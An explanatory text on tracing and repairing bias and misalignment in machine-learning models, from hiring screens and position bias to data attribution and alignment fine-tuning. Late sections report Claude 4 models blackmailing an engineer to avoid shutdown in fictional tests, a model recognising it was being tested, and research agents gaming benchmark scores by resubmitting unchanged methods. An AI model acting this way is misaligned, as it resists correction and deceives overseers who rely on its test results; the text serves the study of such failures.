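Each comparison needs a suitable baseline. If reviewers relabel 2,000 of the firm's 50,000 records, a model trained on those 2,000 may do worse than the original model because it had fewer training examples. The engineer should compare it with a model trained on the same records with their old labels.

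The test cases matter just as much. Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model that improved on tasks marked 2025 with training on such tasks but still did badly on tasks marked 2026 and 2027. An engineer who tested only on 2025 tasks would have concluded that longer training was solving the problem.

Small differences may also be due to chance. On a test set of 1,000 applications, a fall in the error rate from 7% to 6% means 60 errors instead of 70. If the new model corrected 20 old errors and made 10 new ones, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. A larger test set and several training runs would give a clearer answer.

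### When the order of the changes matters

Suppose a hiring screen errs on 18% of a carefully labelled test set. The unavoidable error is 5%, because some application forms don't contain enough information for anyone to judge them correctly. An engineer corrects the training labels, and the error falls to 11%. A richer architecture then reduces it to 7%, and longer training reduces it to 6%. The engineer credits the data with 7 percentage points of the improvement, the architecture with 4 and the training with 1.

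A colleague changes the architecture first instead. With the old labels, the richer architecture reduces the error only from 18% to 17%, and correcting the labels then reduces it to 7%. Measured in this order, the architecture accounts for 1 percentage point of the improvement and the corrected labels for 10.

| | Old labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original architecture | 18% | 11% |
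| Richer architecture | 17% | 7% |

Neither of them has made a mistake. Changing the labels alone removes 7 points and changing the architecture alone removes 1, but making both changes removes 11. The extra 3 points disappear only when both changes are in place, which statisticians call an interaction. This could easily happen if past recruiters judged applicants by a cruder rule than the firm wants. The original architecture can already copy the crude rule, so a richer one helps little with the old labels. The extra flexibility becomes useful once the labels follow the firm's more complicated rule.

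If the firm can make only one change, correcting the labels is the better choice, and none of the architectures tested makes up for the old labels. The richer architecture is worth much more after the correction than before it, so the firm shouldn't reject it based on the first trial. Averaging the gains over the two orders of making the changes gives the data 8.5 points and the architecture 2.5. This is a reasonable way to divide the credit, but neither number predicts the effect of an actual change. The equation for the three gaps instead measures the architecture gap with the labels already correct, which roughly corresponds to the engineer's 4 points.

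The evidence about training is weaker. The firm has tried only five of the eight possible combinations of the three changes. Longer training on the old labels might have increased the error, as it did in the simple job screen. The final error is also still 1 point above the unavoidable 5%. The cause may be a few remaining wrong labels, a goal that fits the data almost as well, or a poor estimate of the unavoidable error.

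### A model that favours the first candidate

Many language models prefer whichever candidate comes first in a list, and this bias has several possible causes. The architecture gives early text extra influence. The fine-tuning data may have put the right answer first, as in the experiment where it was always option A. People also tend to name their best option first, so a model could learn the habit from ordinary text. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in strong reward models too, which could pass it on to the language models trained with them.

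The easiest test is to remove any worked examples from the prompt. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer through all four positions in a multiple-choice exam and measured the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy. Adding five examples to the prompt raised DeepSeek-V3.2's gap from 1.6 to 10.1 percentage points. In a case like this, an engineer can remove much of the bias by removing the examples, without retraining the model.

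If the preference remains, the engineer can test copies of the model saved after each stage of training. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* did this for the values that Olmo-3, an open model, expressed in its answers. The values changed most during instruction and preference fine-tuning and least during the final reinforcement learning. If a preference for the first candidate appeared only after preference fine-tuning, the engineer would suspect the comparisons or the reward model. If it was there after pretraining, the architecture or the pretraining text could still be the cause. Testing an untrained network isn't enough to tell which, because it shows where influence is concentrated but can't judge candidates.

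The most informative experiment reverses the pattern in the data. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, did this with dense retrievers, which find documents by comparing numerical representations of the query and each document. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models separately on four datasets of about 41,000 examples each. The answer to the query was always at the beginning of the document in one dataset, always in the middle in another, always at the end in a third, and equally often in each position in the fourth.

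All eight models became biased toward the part of the document where answers appeared in their training data. When the answer came early in the document, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 after training on early answers and 0.415 after training on late ones. When the answer came late, the scores were 0.407 and 0.702. A fixed effect of the architecture can't explain this reversal. On one benchmark, models trained on balanced data still scored 7% to 14% lower at their worst position than at their best. The remaining gap might come from the architecture or from pretraining, since the eight models differed in both.

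Ordinary benchmarks could have hidden the problem. On three standard test sets, the models trained on early answers had the best average score, 0.393 compared with 0.345 for those trained on balanced data. In two of the three test sets, the answer is mostly near the beginning, so a bias toward early answers raises the score.

An engineer could adapt this design to hiring by fine-tuning one copy of the model on lists with the best candidate first and another on lists with the best candidate last. To test the effect of people's habits in ordering lists, the engineer could train two small models from scratch on the same text, but shuffle the lists in one copy of the text wherever their order doesn't matter. If the model trained on shuffled lists has a weaker preference for the first candidate, those habits are at least part of the cause.

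The attention mask that hides the order of the options is less useful for telling the causes apart, because it removes a preference for the first option whatever caused it.

### Tracing behaviour to training examples

If the data are at fault, the engineer will want to know which examples are responsible. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain and see what changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a refinement called datamodels, in which researchers train many models on random parts of the data and fit a linear formula that predicts a model's output from the examples it saw. Methods based on retraining are infeasible for a large language model because, according to *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025), they typically need tens of thousands of runs for reliable results.

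Influence functions estimate the effect from a single trained model. Let f be a measure of the behaviour and L(z) the loss on training example z. The estimated effect of giving z slightly more weight is

influence = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇f and ∇L(z) list how steeply f and the loss change with each parameter, and H describes how the slopes of the training loss themselves change as the parameters move. Removing one of n examples should change f by about −influence/n.

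Suppose a model has one parameter, its estimate of a typical rating, and learns from five ratings of 9 and five of 1. With half the squared difference as the loss, the parameter settles at 5. Each rating of 9 has an influence of 4, which is divided by the ten ratings to give a predicted fall of 0.4 if one 9 is removed. The actual fall is 0.44. If all five 9s are removed, the predicted fall is 2, but the actual fall is 4. The prediction is good for one example and poor for a large group because the influence formula assumes a small change.

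Estimates of a single training example's influence can be quite accurate in small models. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 512 short texts, then retrained it without each of 50 texts in turn. The estimated ranking of the texts by influence had an average correlation of 0.845 with the true ranking from retraining. Their software runs on models with 110 billion parameters using four H200 processors, but they checked its accuracy only on models with up to 7 billion.

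Larger training steps and longer training make the estimates worse, because small errors accumulate. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B with the smallest steps they tried and 0.28 with the largest. With an older method that ignored how the model's optimiser adjusts its steps, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.16.

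Tracing also gets harder when many documents have the same effect on the model. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents were responsible. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK found the right one about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. EK-FAC, a common way of approximating influence functions, fell from 70% to 45%. Changing how the methods score individual words improved their results by 35 to 72 percentage points. A simple keyword search did well throughout, but it won't help much with a trait such as flattery, which can appear in any words.

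Faster methods score each training example by how closely it matches a probe, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the behaviour. In *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the simplest probe and 1,161 seconds with influence functions. At those rates, a million examples would take about 16 hours with the probe and 13 days with influence functions. When the researchers removed the top-ranked examples and retrained the model, the probes often performed about as well as influence functions.

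### Whether removing the examples removes the behaviour

Retraining without the suspected examples is the best check on any of these methods, and the results have been mixed. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, studied a model that gave misaligned answers 45% of the time after fine-tuning on bad career advice. Removing the most influential 20% of the examples reduced the rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random 20% made hardly any difference. With 12 training runs for each condition, this is good evidence that the ranking is informative. But even training on the least influential examples alone produced a misaligned model.

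Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* had more success with the open model OLMo 2. During preference fine-tuning, the model had learned to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Retraining without 30,000 of the 378,000 comparisons reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those comparisons reduced harmful answers by 78%, and leaving out data from four of the 20 models that had written the responses reduced them by 84%. Using the probe cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having a language model read everything.

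Removing the comparisons is a cleaner test of the cause than swapping their labels, because swapping also trains the model on 30,000 examples of the opposite preference. That training might have reduced the behaviour whatever had caused it. The swap therefore doesn't prove that the labels were at fault, although many of the comparisons did favour a harmful response over a refusal.

In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples and used several tracing methods to find the ones behind habits such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% or 25% of examples that these methods ranked highest generally worked no better than removing examples at random, except for the habit of refusing harmful requests. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained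 both "valid" and a word such as "feeling", yet removing 10% of the examples did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also brought out most of the habits.

They suspect that the model already had these habits and that fine-tuning only brought them out. A commenter on Rosser and Lee's post could not reproduce the initial result of 29% before fine-tuning and 96% after it, and got 69% for the model before fine-tuning. The discrepancy may come from different questions, but it would fit the suspicion that fine-tuning taught the model less than it seemed to.

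Rosser and Lee also ran a control in which they knew the cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary ones, and a model trained on the mix gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. When a language model chose which half of the examples to remove, the rate fell to zero. It fell to 2.7% with a probe and to 12.2% with EK-FAC, which was not much better than the 13.9% from random removal. At least two of the methods could therefore find a concentrated cause, so a simple mistake in the procedure probably doesn't explain why they failed on the other habits.

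If removing training examples doesn't change a model's behaviour, they may still have contributed to it, because other examples may teach the same thing. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used influence functions to choose 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples for their estimated effect on whether a model admits that it can't answer a question. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects in four models. Rewriting their answers changed the behaviour much more than rewriting the answers in randomly chosen examples did. This suggests that rewriting the chosen examples is a good way to teach a model new behaviour, but it doesn't establish that they caused the original behaviour.

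*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* points out a more basic limit. Every behaviour has a most influential training example, so finding it doesn't explain why the model didn't follow the examples that taught the opposite. Reading the most influential examples can also mislead, since subliminal learning can pass on a trait through examples that never mention it.

### What outsiders can establish

People who see only a model's outputs can still run experiments, because they choose its inputs. By swapping two candidates and changing nothing else, they can show that order affects the verdict and measure how often. They can also find which conditions make the effect worse. Li and colleagues tested models through the companies' public interfaces and found that GPT-5.2's accuracy varied with the position of the answer by 3.6 percentage points in English and 20.8 points in Chinese. These tests can't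 show whether the difference between the languages comes from the training text, the tokeniser or later fine-tuning.

Testing a model on more inputs won't necessarily reveal why it is misaligned. A job screen that judges applicants only by their degrees might have the same parameters whether it resulted from biased records or an unlucky choice of initial parameters. In that case, no set of test applications could show which cause produced it, and an outsider would need some information about how the developer built it.

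Comparing versions of a model can help narrow down the cause of a bias. If the bias appears after an update, something in the update probably caused it, though the developer may have changed the data, the training and the hidden instructions at the same time. Finding the same bias in models from several companies is weaker evidence about its cause, because those models have similar architectures and were trained on much of the same text. Outsiders can run the experiments on open models such as OLMo, but another company's model may have acquired the same bias in a different way.

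Even when a company cooperates, its model can change before investigators finish studying it. In 2020 the lender Upstart agreed to an investigation with the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax. As Black and Stoyanovich's collection recounts, the investigators found a legally relevant difference between the rates at which the model selected Black and White applicants. They then trained models on different combinations of inputs and found one that was fairer but somewhat less accurate. By then, Upstart had updated its own model. Outside investigators therefore need the developer to keep the old version available, or they may end up explaining a fault in a model that is no longer in use.

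## Choosing a repair and testing that it holds

Knowing the cause narrows the choice of repair. Relabelling old applications won't help a screening model whose architecture can't express the firm's rule. If the labels are bad, a more expressive network will only fit them more closely. Even a suitable repair may fix only the cases its designers considered, and testing for this can take more work than the repair.

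### Correcting biased records

Reweighting is usually the easiest repair for biased records. It keeps every record and label, and changes only how much each record counts in the training loss. Suppose a firm has records of 1,000 equally qualified applicants, 500 from each of two groups, and past recruiters hired 60% of group A and 40% of group B. If hiring had been unrelated to group, each of the four combinations of group and hiring outcome would contain 250 people. Each record's weight is 250 divided by the actual number of people in its combination.

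| | Records | Weight of each | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, hired | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Group A, rejected | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Group B, hired | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Group B, rejected | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |

A model trained with log loss on the weighted records gives both groups a score of 0.5, instead of 0.6 for one and 0.4 for the other. The estimates are about as precise as those from 960 unweighted records, so the firm loses very little precision.

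The weights are justified only if both groups deserved the same hiring rate, and they leave every label unchanged. If recruiters turned down people in group B because of career breaks, the weighted records still list those people as rejections, and the model can still learn to mark applicants down for career breaks. Reweighting also adds no information. To make 25 records from a small group count as much as 10,000 from a large one, each needs a weight of 400, so one wrong label in the small group counts as much as 400 in the large one. If a network already fits every record perfectly, reweighting may change nothing, because a loss of zero multiplied by any weight is still zero.

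Relabelling deals with wrong labels directly, and it removed most of the measured bias in the health-care algorithm. Its main drawback is the time it takes reviewers. At five minutes each, 50,000 job applications would take more than 4,000 hours to review.

Sometimes testing a sample of people is enough to correct a model. In an earlier example, doctors diagnosed 90% of cases in one group and 60% in another, so a model learned disease risks of 18% and 12% instead of 20%. A clinic could test a random sample from each group, estimate the share of cases that doctors catch, and divide the model's risk for that group by that share. Both 18/0.9 and 12/0.6 give the correct 20%. To estimate the 60% to within five percentage points, the clinic would need about 370 people with the disease, which means testing about 1,850 people from that group. The correction is only right on average, though. If doctors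 mostly miss cases in younger patients, dividing everyone's risk by 0.6 will still understate the risk for the young.

When a group is missing from the records, someone has to collect new cases from that group. The first few help most, because halving the typical error in an estimated success rate takes four times as many records.

Another option is worst-group training, which minimizes the highest loss of any group instead of the average loss. Suppose one version of a screen errs on 4% of applicants from a group that makes up nine tenths of the total and on 20% of the rest, while another errs on 6% and 8%. The average error is 5.6% for the first and 6.2% for the second, so ordinary training favours the first and worst-group training favours the second. Most people would probably accept that trade. But if the small group's outcomes are simply harder to predict, the method may keep sacrificing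 accuracy on other groups for very little gain. The search for high-regret levels described earlier applies the same idea to agents.

Most of these repairs require the developer to know who belongs to which group. *Bias in the Machine?* (Arriagada-Bruneau, 2026) repeats Hooker's point that fixing the data requires knowing in advance which attributes matter and having complete, reliable labels for them. *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* (Nieto, Larrazabal and colleagues, 2021) notes that some attributes, such as gender identity, are hard to record, and that anonymising records to protect privacy makes them less useful for checking results by group.

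Balancing the data can also leave bias in place. Arriagada-Bruneau describes a study by Degelin and colleagues of a language model that recommended research grants. The model remained biased against Black applicants after the researchers balanced the data and removed explicit signs of identity. After balancing, Asian and Hispanic applicants also received disproportionately low recommendations, which a developer would have missed by checking only the group that prompted the repair.

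One argument for leaving a biased model alone is Jamie Brandon's warning, quoted by Arriagada-Bruneau, that "debiasing" a model hides evidence of injustice that managers and the public ought to see. That is a good reason to keep the old model and its records for study, but it doesn't justify continuing to use the model to reject people.

### When a change to the loss is cheapest

A developer can sometimes compensate for biased data or a limited architecture by changing the loss function, even if it didn't cause the problem. Nieto and colleagues point out that resampling or reweighting can't always fix a dataset, because human records reflect existing inequalities. If people can write their standard of fairness as a formula, developers can add it to the loss.

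In the hiring example, let q_A and q_B be the model's scores for the two groups. With squared error and a penalty on the difference between the groups, training minimizes

½(q_A − 0.6)² + ½(q_B − 0.4)² + μ(q_A − q_B)²

plus a constant, where μ sets the strength of the penalty. The gap between the best scores is then 0.2/(1 + 4μ). It is 0.2 without the penalty and 0.04 with μ at 1. This takes one line of code and a new training run, so it may be the best choice for a firm that can't get better labels.

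The same change would do harm if the groups really differed, as they may in their risk of a disease. Like the weights, it does not correct the errors within each group.

Changing the loss can also help when the architecture is too simple. In the example where a feature had opposite meanings in two groups, training on squared error led to twice as many mistakes as the best linear classifier makes, so a loss closer to a count of mistakes could halve them. Removing the remaining mistakes requires the richer architecture, whatever the loss or weights.

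### Averaging over the order of the candidates

The attention mask described earlier fixes position bias by making a model's answer independent of the order of the options. Applying the mask requires access to the model's internals, which many firms lack because they only rent a model through an interface. These firms can instead ask the model about the options in every order and average its answers.

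Suppose a firm uses a model to compare two candidates, and the model puts the probability that Ana is better at 70% when she is listed first and 45% when she is listed second. The average is 57.5%, whichever order the firm starts with. Counting wins would give a false tie, because Ana wins in one order and loses in the other even though her average probability is above 50%.

When the bias is strong, it may be better to average log-odds than probabilities. Suppose Ana's log-odds on merit are m, and that being listed first adds b to them while being listed second subtracts b. The two orders give m + b and m − b, which average to m. If m is 0.4 and b is 4, the model's probabilities are 98.8% and 2.7%. Their average is 50.7%, which is close to even, while averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 59.9%. This method is exact only if the bias adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, but the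 position effects in earlier experiments varied with the quality of the candidates.

Testing two candidates in both orders takes two runs, which doubles the cost. Four candidates have 24 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so for long lists a firm has to use a random sample of orders. If a candidate's score varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 25 random orders will typically be within about 0.04 of the average over all orders. Rotating a list of ten so that each candidate takes every position once requires only ten runs, but candidates mostly keep the same neighbours, which may also affect the result.

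Averaging doesn't help if the model ranks the weaker candidate higher in every order. It also can't make a scalar reward represent a cycle in people's preferences. Developers would need a general preference model for that.

### Changing what a language model reads

Developers can filter a language model's training text or add to it. Filtering has to happen before or during pretraining, so applying it to a finished model means repeating the most expensive stage of training. Developers also have to recognise the harmful text, and a filter can remove text that people want to keep, such as writing in African American English. In the study of writing about AI, adding good examples worked better than filtering, and developers can do it after pretraining.

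Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give the most detailed account of such a repair in commercial models. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first considered whether later training had accidentally encouraged this, but that seemed unlikely because misalignment kept falling during reinforcement learning. They concluded that the safety training had a gap, since it consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the tests had the model act on its own with software tools. In that unfamiliar setting, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned from its pretraining text to expect from an AI in a dramatic story. In one of the tests, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

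The obvious repair was to train the model on examples of it resisting similar temptations. The researchers compared this with training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the misaligned action, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
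|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice achieved as much as training on 28 times as many tokens of test-like data. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit, whereas Kutasov and colleagues report that training on test-like cases did not reduce misalignment on held-out audits. Such training can therefore leave a developer worse informed, because the test no longer detects a fault that may still be there. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

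The subject of the advice explains at most part of the improvement. Before training, a model had rewritten each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on answers that hadn't been rewritten left the misalignment rate at 19%, barely lower than with no training. The quality of the reasoning evidently mattered a lot in both kinds of data, and a developer who copied only the idea of giving advice might gain very little.

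Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though few of them resembled the tests. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harmful behaviour.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a less successful attempt. OpenAI took a model about the size of its o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 synthetic documents about AI systems that behaved well, a second on as many about AI systems that behaved badly, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through reinforcement learning on subjects such as maths and coding. On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In most conversation tests, the two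 copies trained on the documents did about equally well, and at least as well as the third. When the models acted as agents, average scores did not differ significantly, and in some tests the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did best.

Several differences could explain why Anthropic's documents had a more lasting effect. OpenAI's documents described choices between an aligned and a misaligned action, while Anthropic's also described a whole character and its principles. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so nothing in the later stages reinforced what the model had learned from the documents. The companies also used different models and tests. Adding text about good behavior therefore may not help, especially if a long period of other training follows.

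In December 2026, seven months after Anthropic published its results, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written on behalf of another Anthropic team, reported that alignment training often generalises poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice data, which shows that some training carries over. Kutasov and colleagues themselves found that even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what it thinks than when asked what Claude thinks, so the training had not fully matched the model's stated views to the character's.

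### Repairs found by AI agents

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested repairs on a larger scale by having AI agents invent them. The study covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and social bias, in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one processor, and shared their results.

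The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

so raising a score from 0.5 to 0.8 counts as 60%. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. With results of 80%, 80% and 10%, the geometric mean is 40%, while an ordinary average would be 57%. A method therefore gained little by excelling on some benchmarks and neglecting another.

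In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report best results for each failure ranging from 26% for sycophancy and 39% for concealing uncertainty to 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the top methods beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced the bad behaviour in almost all automated audits, in which another model invented new scenarios.

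The variety of benchmarks seems to have been essential. Chen and colleagues let one team work on only a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing. The team's best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but the results on two others for the same failure were 2.0% and −11.9%. They repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, and gave three teams a different benchmark each. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but its best method made almost no difference on average to the benchmarks the team hadn't seen.

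The repairs also lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed the study's check for lost abilities because, with only 200 prompts, it could not reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Using four times as many prompts would have halved that threshold.

Choosing the best of many attempts also exaggerates success. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. The agents sometimes exploited this by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of attempts, and most of it was of this kind. The audits are better evidence than the benchmarks because nobody used the audit results to choose the winners.

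*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated research could lead people to believe a dangerous AI is safe, even if the agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it. Good benchmarks reduce this risk for the ten failures studied here, but the agents have no score to improve when nobody has learned to measure a failure. The study also didn't test whether the repairs would survive extensive further training.

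### Testing a repair

The most useful test cases differ from those used to make the repair. A firm that corrected its résumé screen using engineers' applications could test it on nurses' applications, other résumé layouts and other languages. As Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out, most alignment methods affect a network's internal workings only indirectly, through the training data, so good results on familiar cases don't show how the network will behave on unfamiliar ones.

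Even if a model never misbehaves in 300 independent tests, it could still misbehave in up to 1% of such situations. It may also have recognised the tests. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests, but it had realised when it was being tested. Tests built from samples of ordinary use are harder to recognise, and a developer can check the result by monitoring the model after release.

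The test set needs enough people from each group to give a reliable error rate for that group. In a test set of 1,000 applications, a group that makes up a tenth of applicants has only 100. If the screen errs on 8% of them, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 13%. The firm should include extra applications from small groups, then weight the results by each group's share of applicants when it calculates the overall error.

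Repeating the training shows whether the repair worked only by luck. If one run in five keeps the old fault, three runs will all appear free of it about half the time, and ten runs about a tenth of the time. The developer should also retest after any later training and on other subjects, because some of the models that had learned to choose option A still chose it on other subjects after retraining.

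The developer should also check whether the repair has caused new faults, especially the opposite of the old one. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may start refusing harmless ones, and one trained not to flatter people may contradict users who are right. These checks have to continue after release because, in uses such as hiring, the applicants and employers change. Arriagada-Bruneau argues that institutions should manage bias continuously instead of treating it as a defect they can remove once.

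### When no repair reaches the target

Sometimes every available repair falls short. The inputs may not contain enough information, the raters may disagree in ways that no single score can satisfy, or, as with COMPAS, the standards may be impossible to meet at the same time. Nieto and colleagues conclude that people then have to decide which criteria of justice to prioritize.

Suppose the best repaired screen rejects 4% of qualified applicants from group A and 9% from group B, while the firm's recruiters reject 10% and 11%. The screen is better for both groups, but it widens the gap between them from one percentage point to five. Someone who cares most about how many qualified applicants are rejected would use the screen. Someone who thinks an employer mustn't judge one group's applicants less accurately than another's would object, and no further measurement can settle their disagreement.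 The firm should choose its standard before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose whichever one its screen meets.

The firm may also be able to limit the screen to approving applicants for interview, and have recruiters read every application it doesn't approve. Nobody then loses a chance because of the screen alone. But the recruiters save less time, and they may trust the screen too much when they read the remaining applications. If the firm can't have recruiters read those applications, can't measure the errors for each group, or can't defend its choice of which standard to give up, it shouldn't use the screen.
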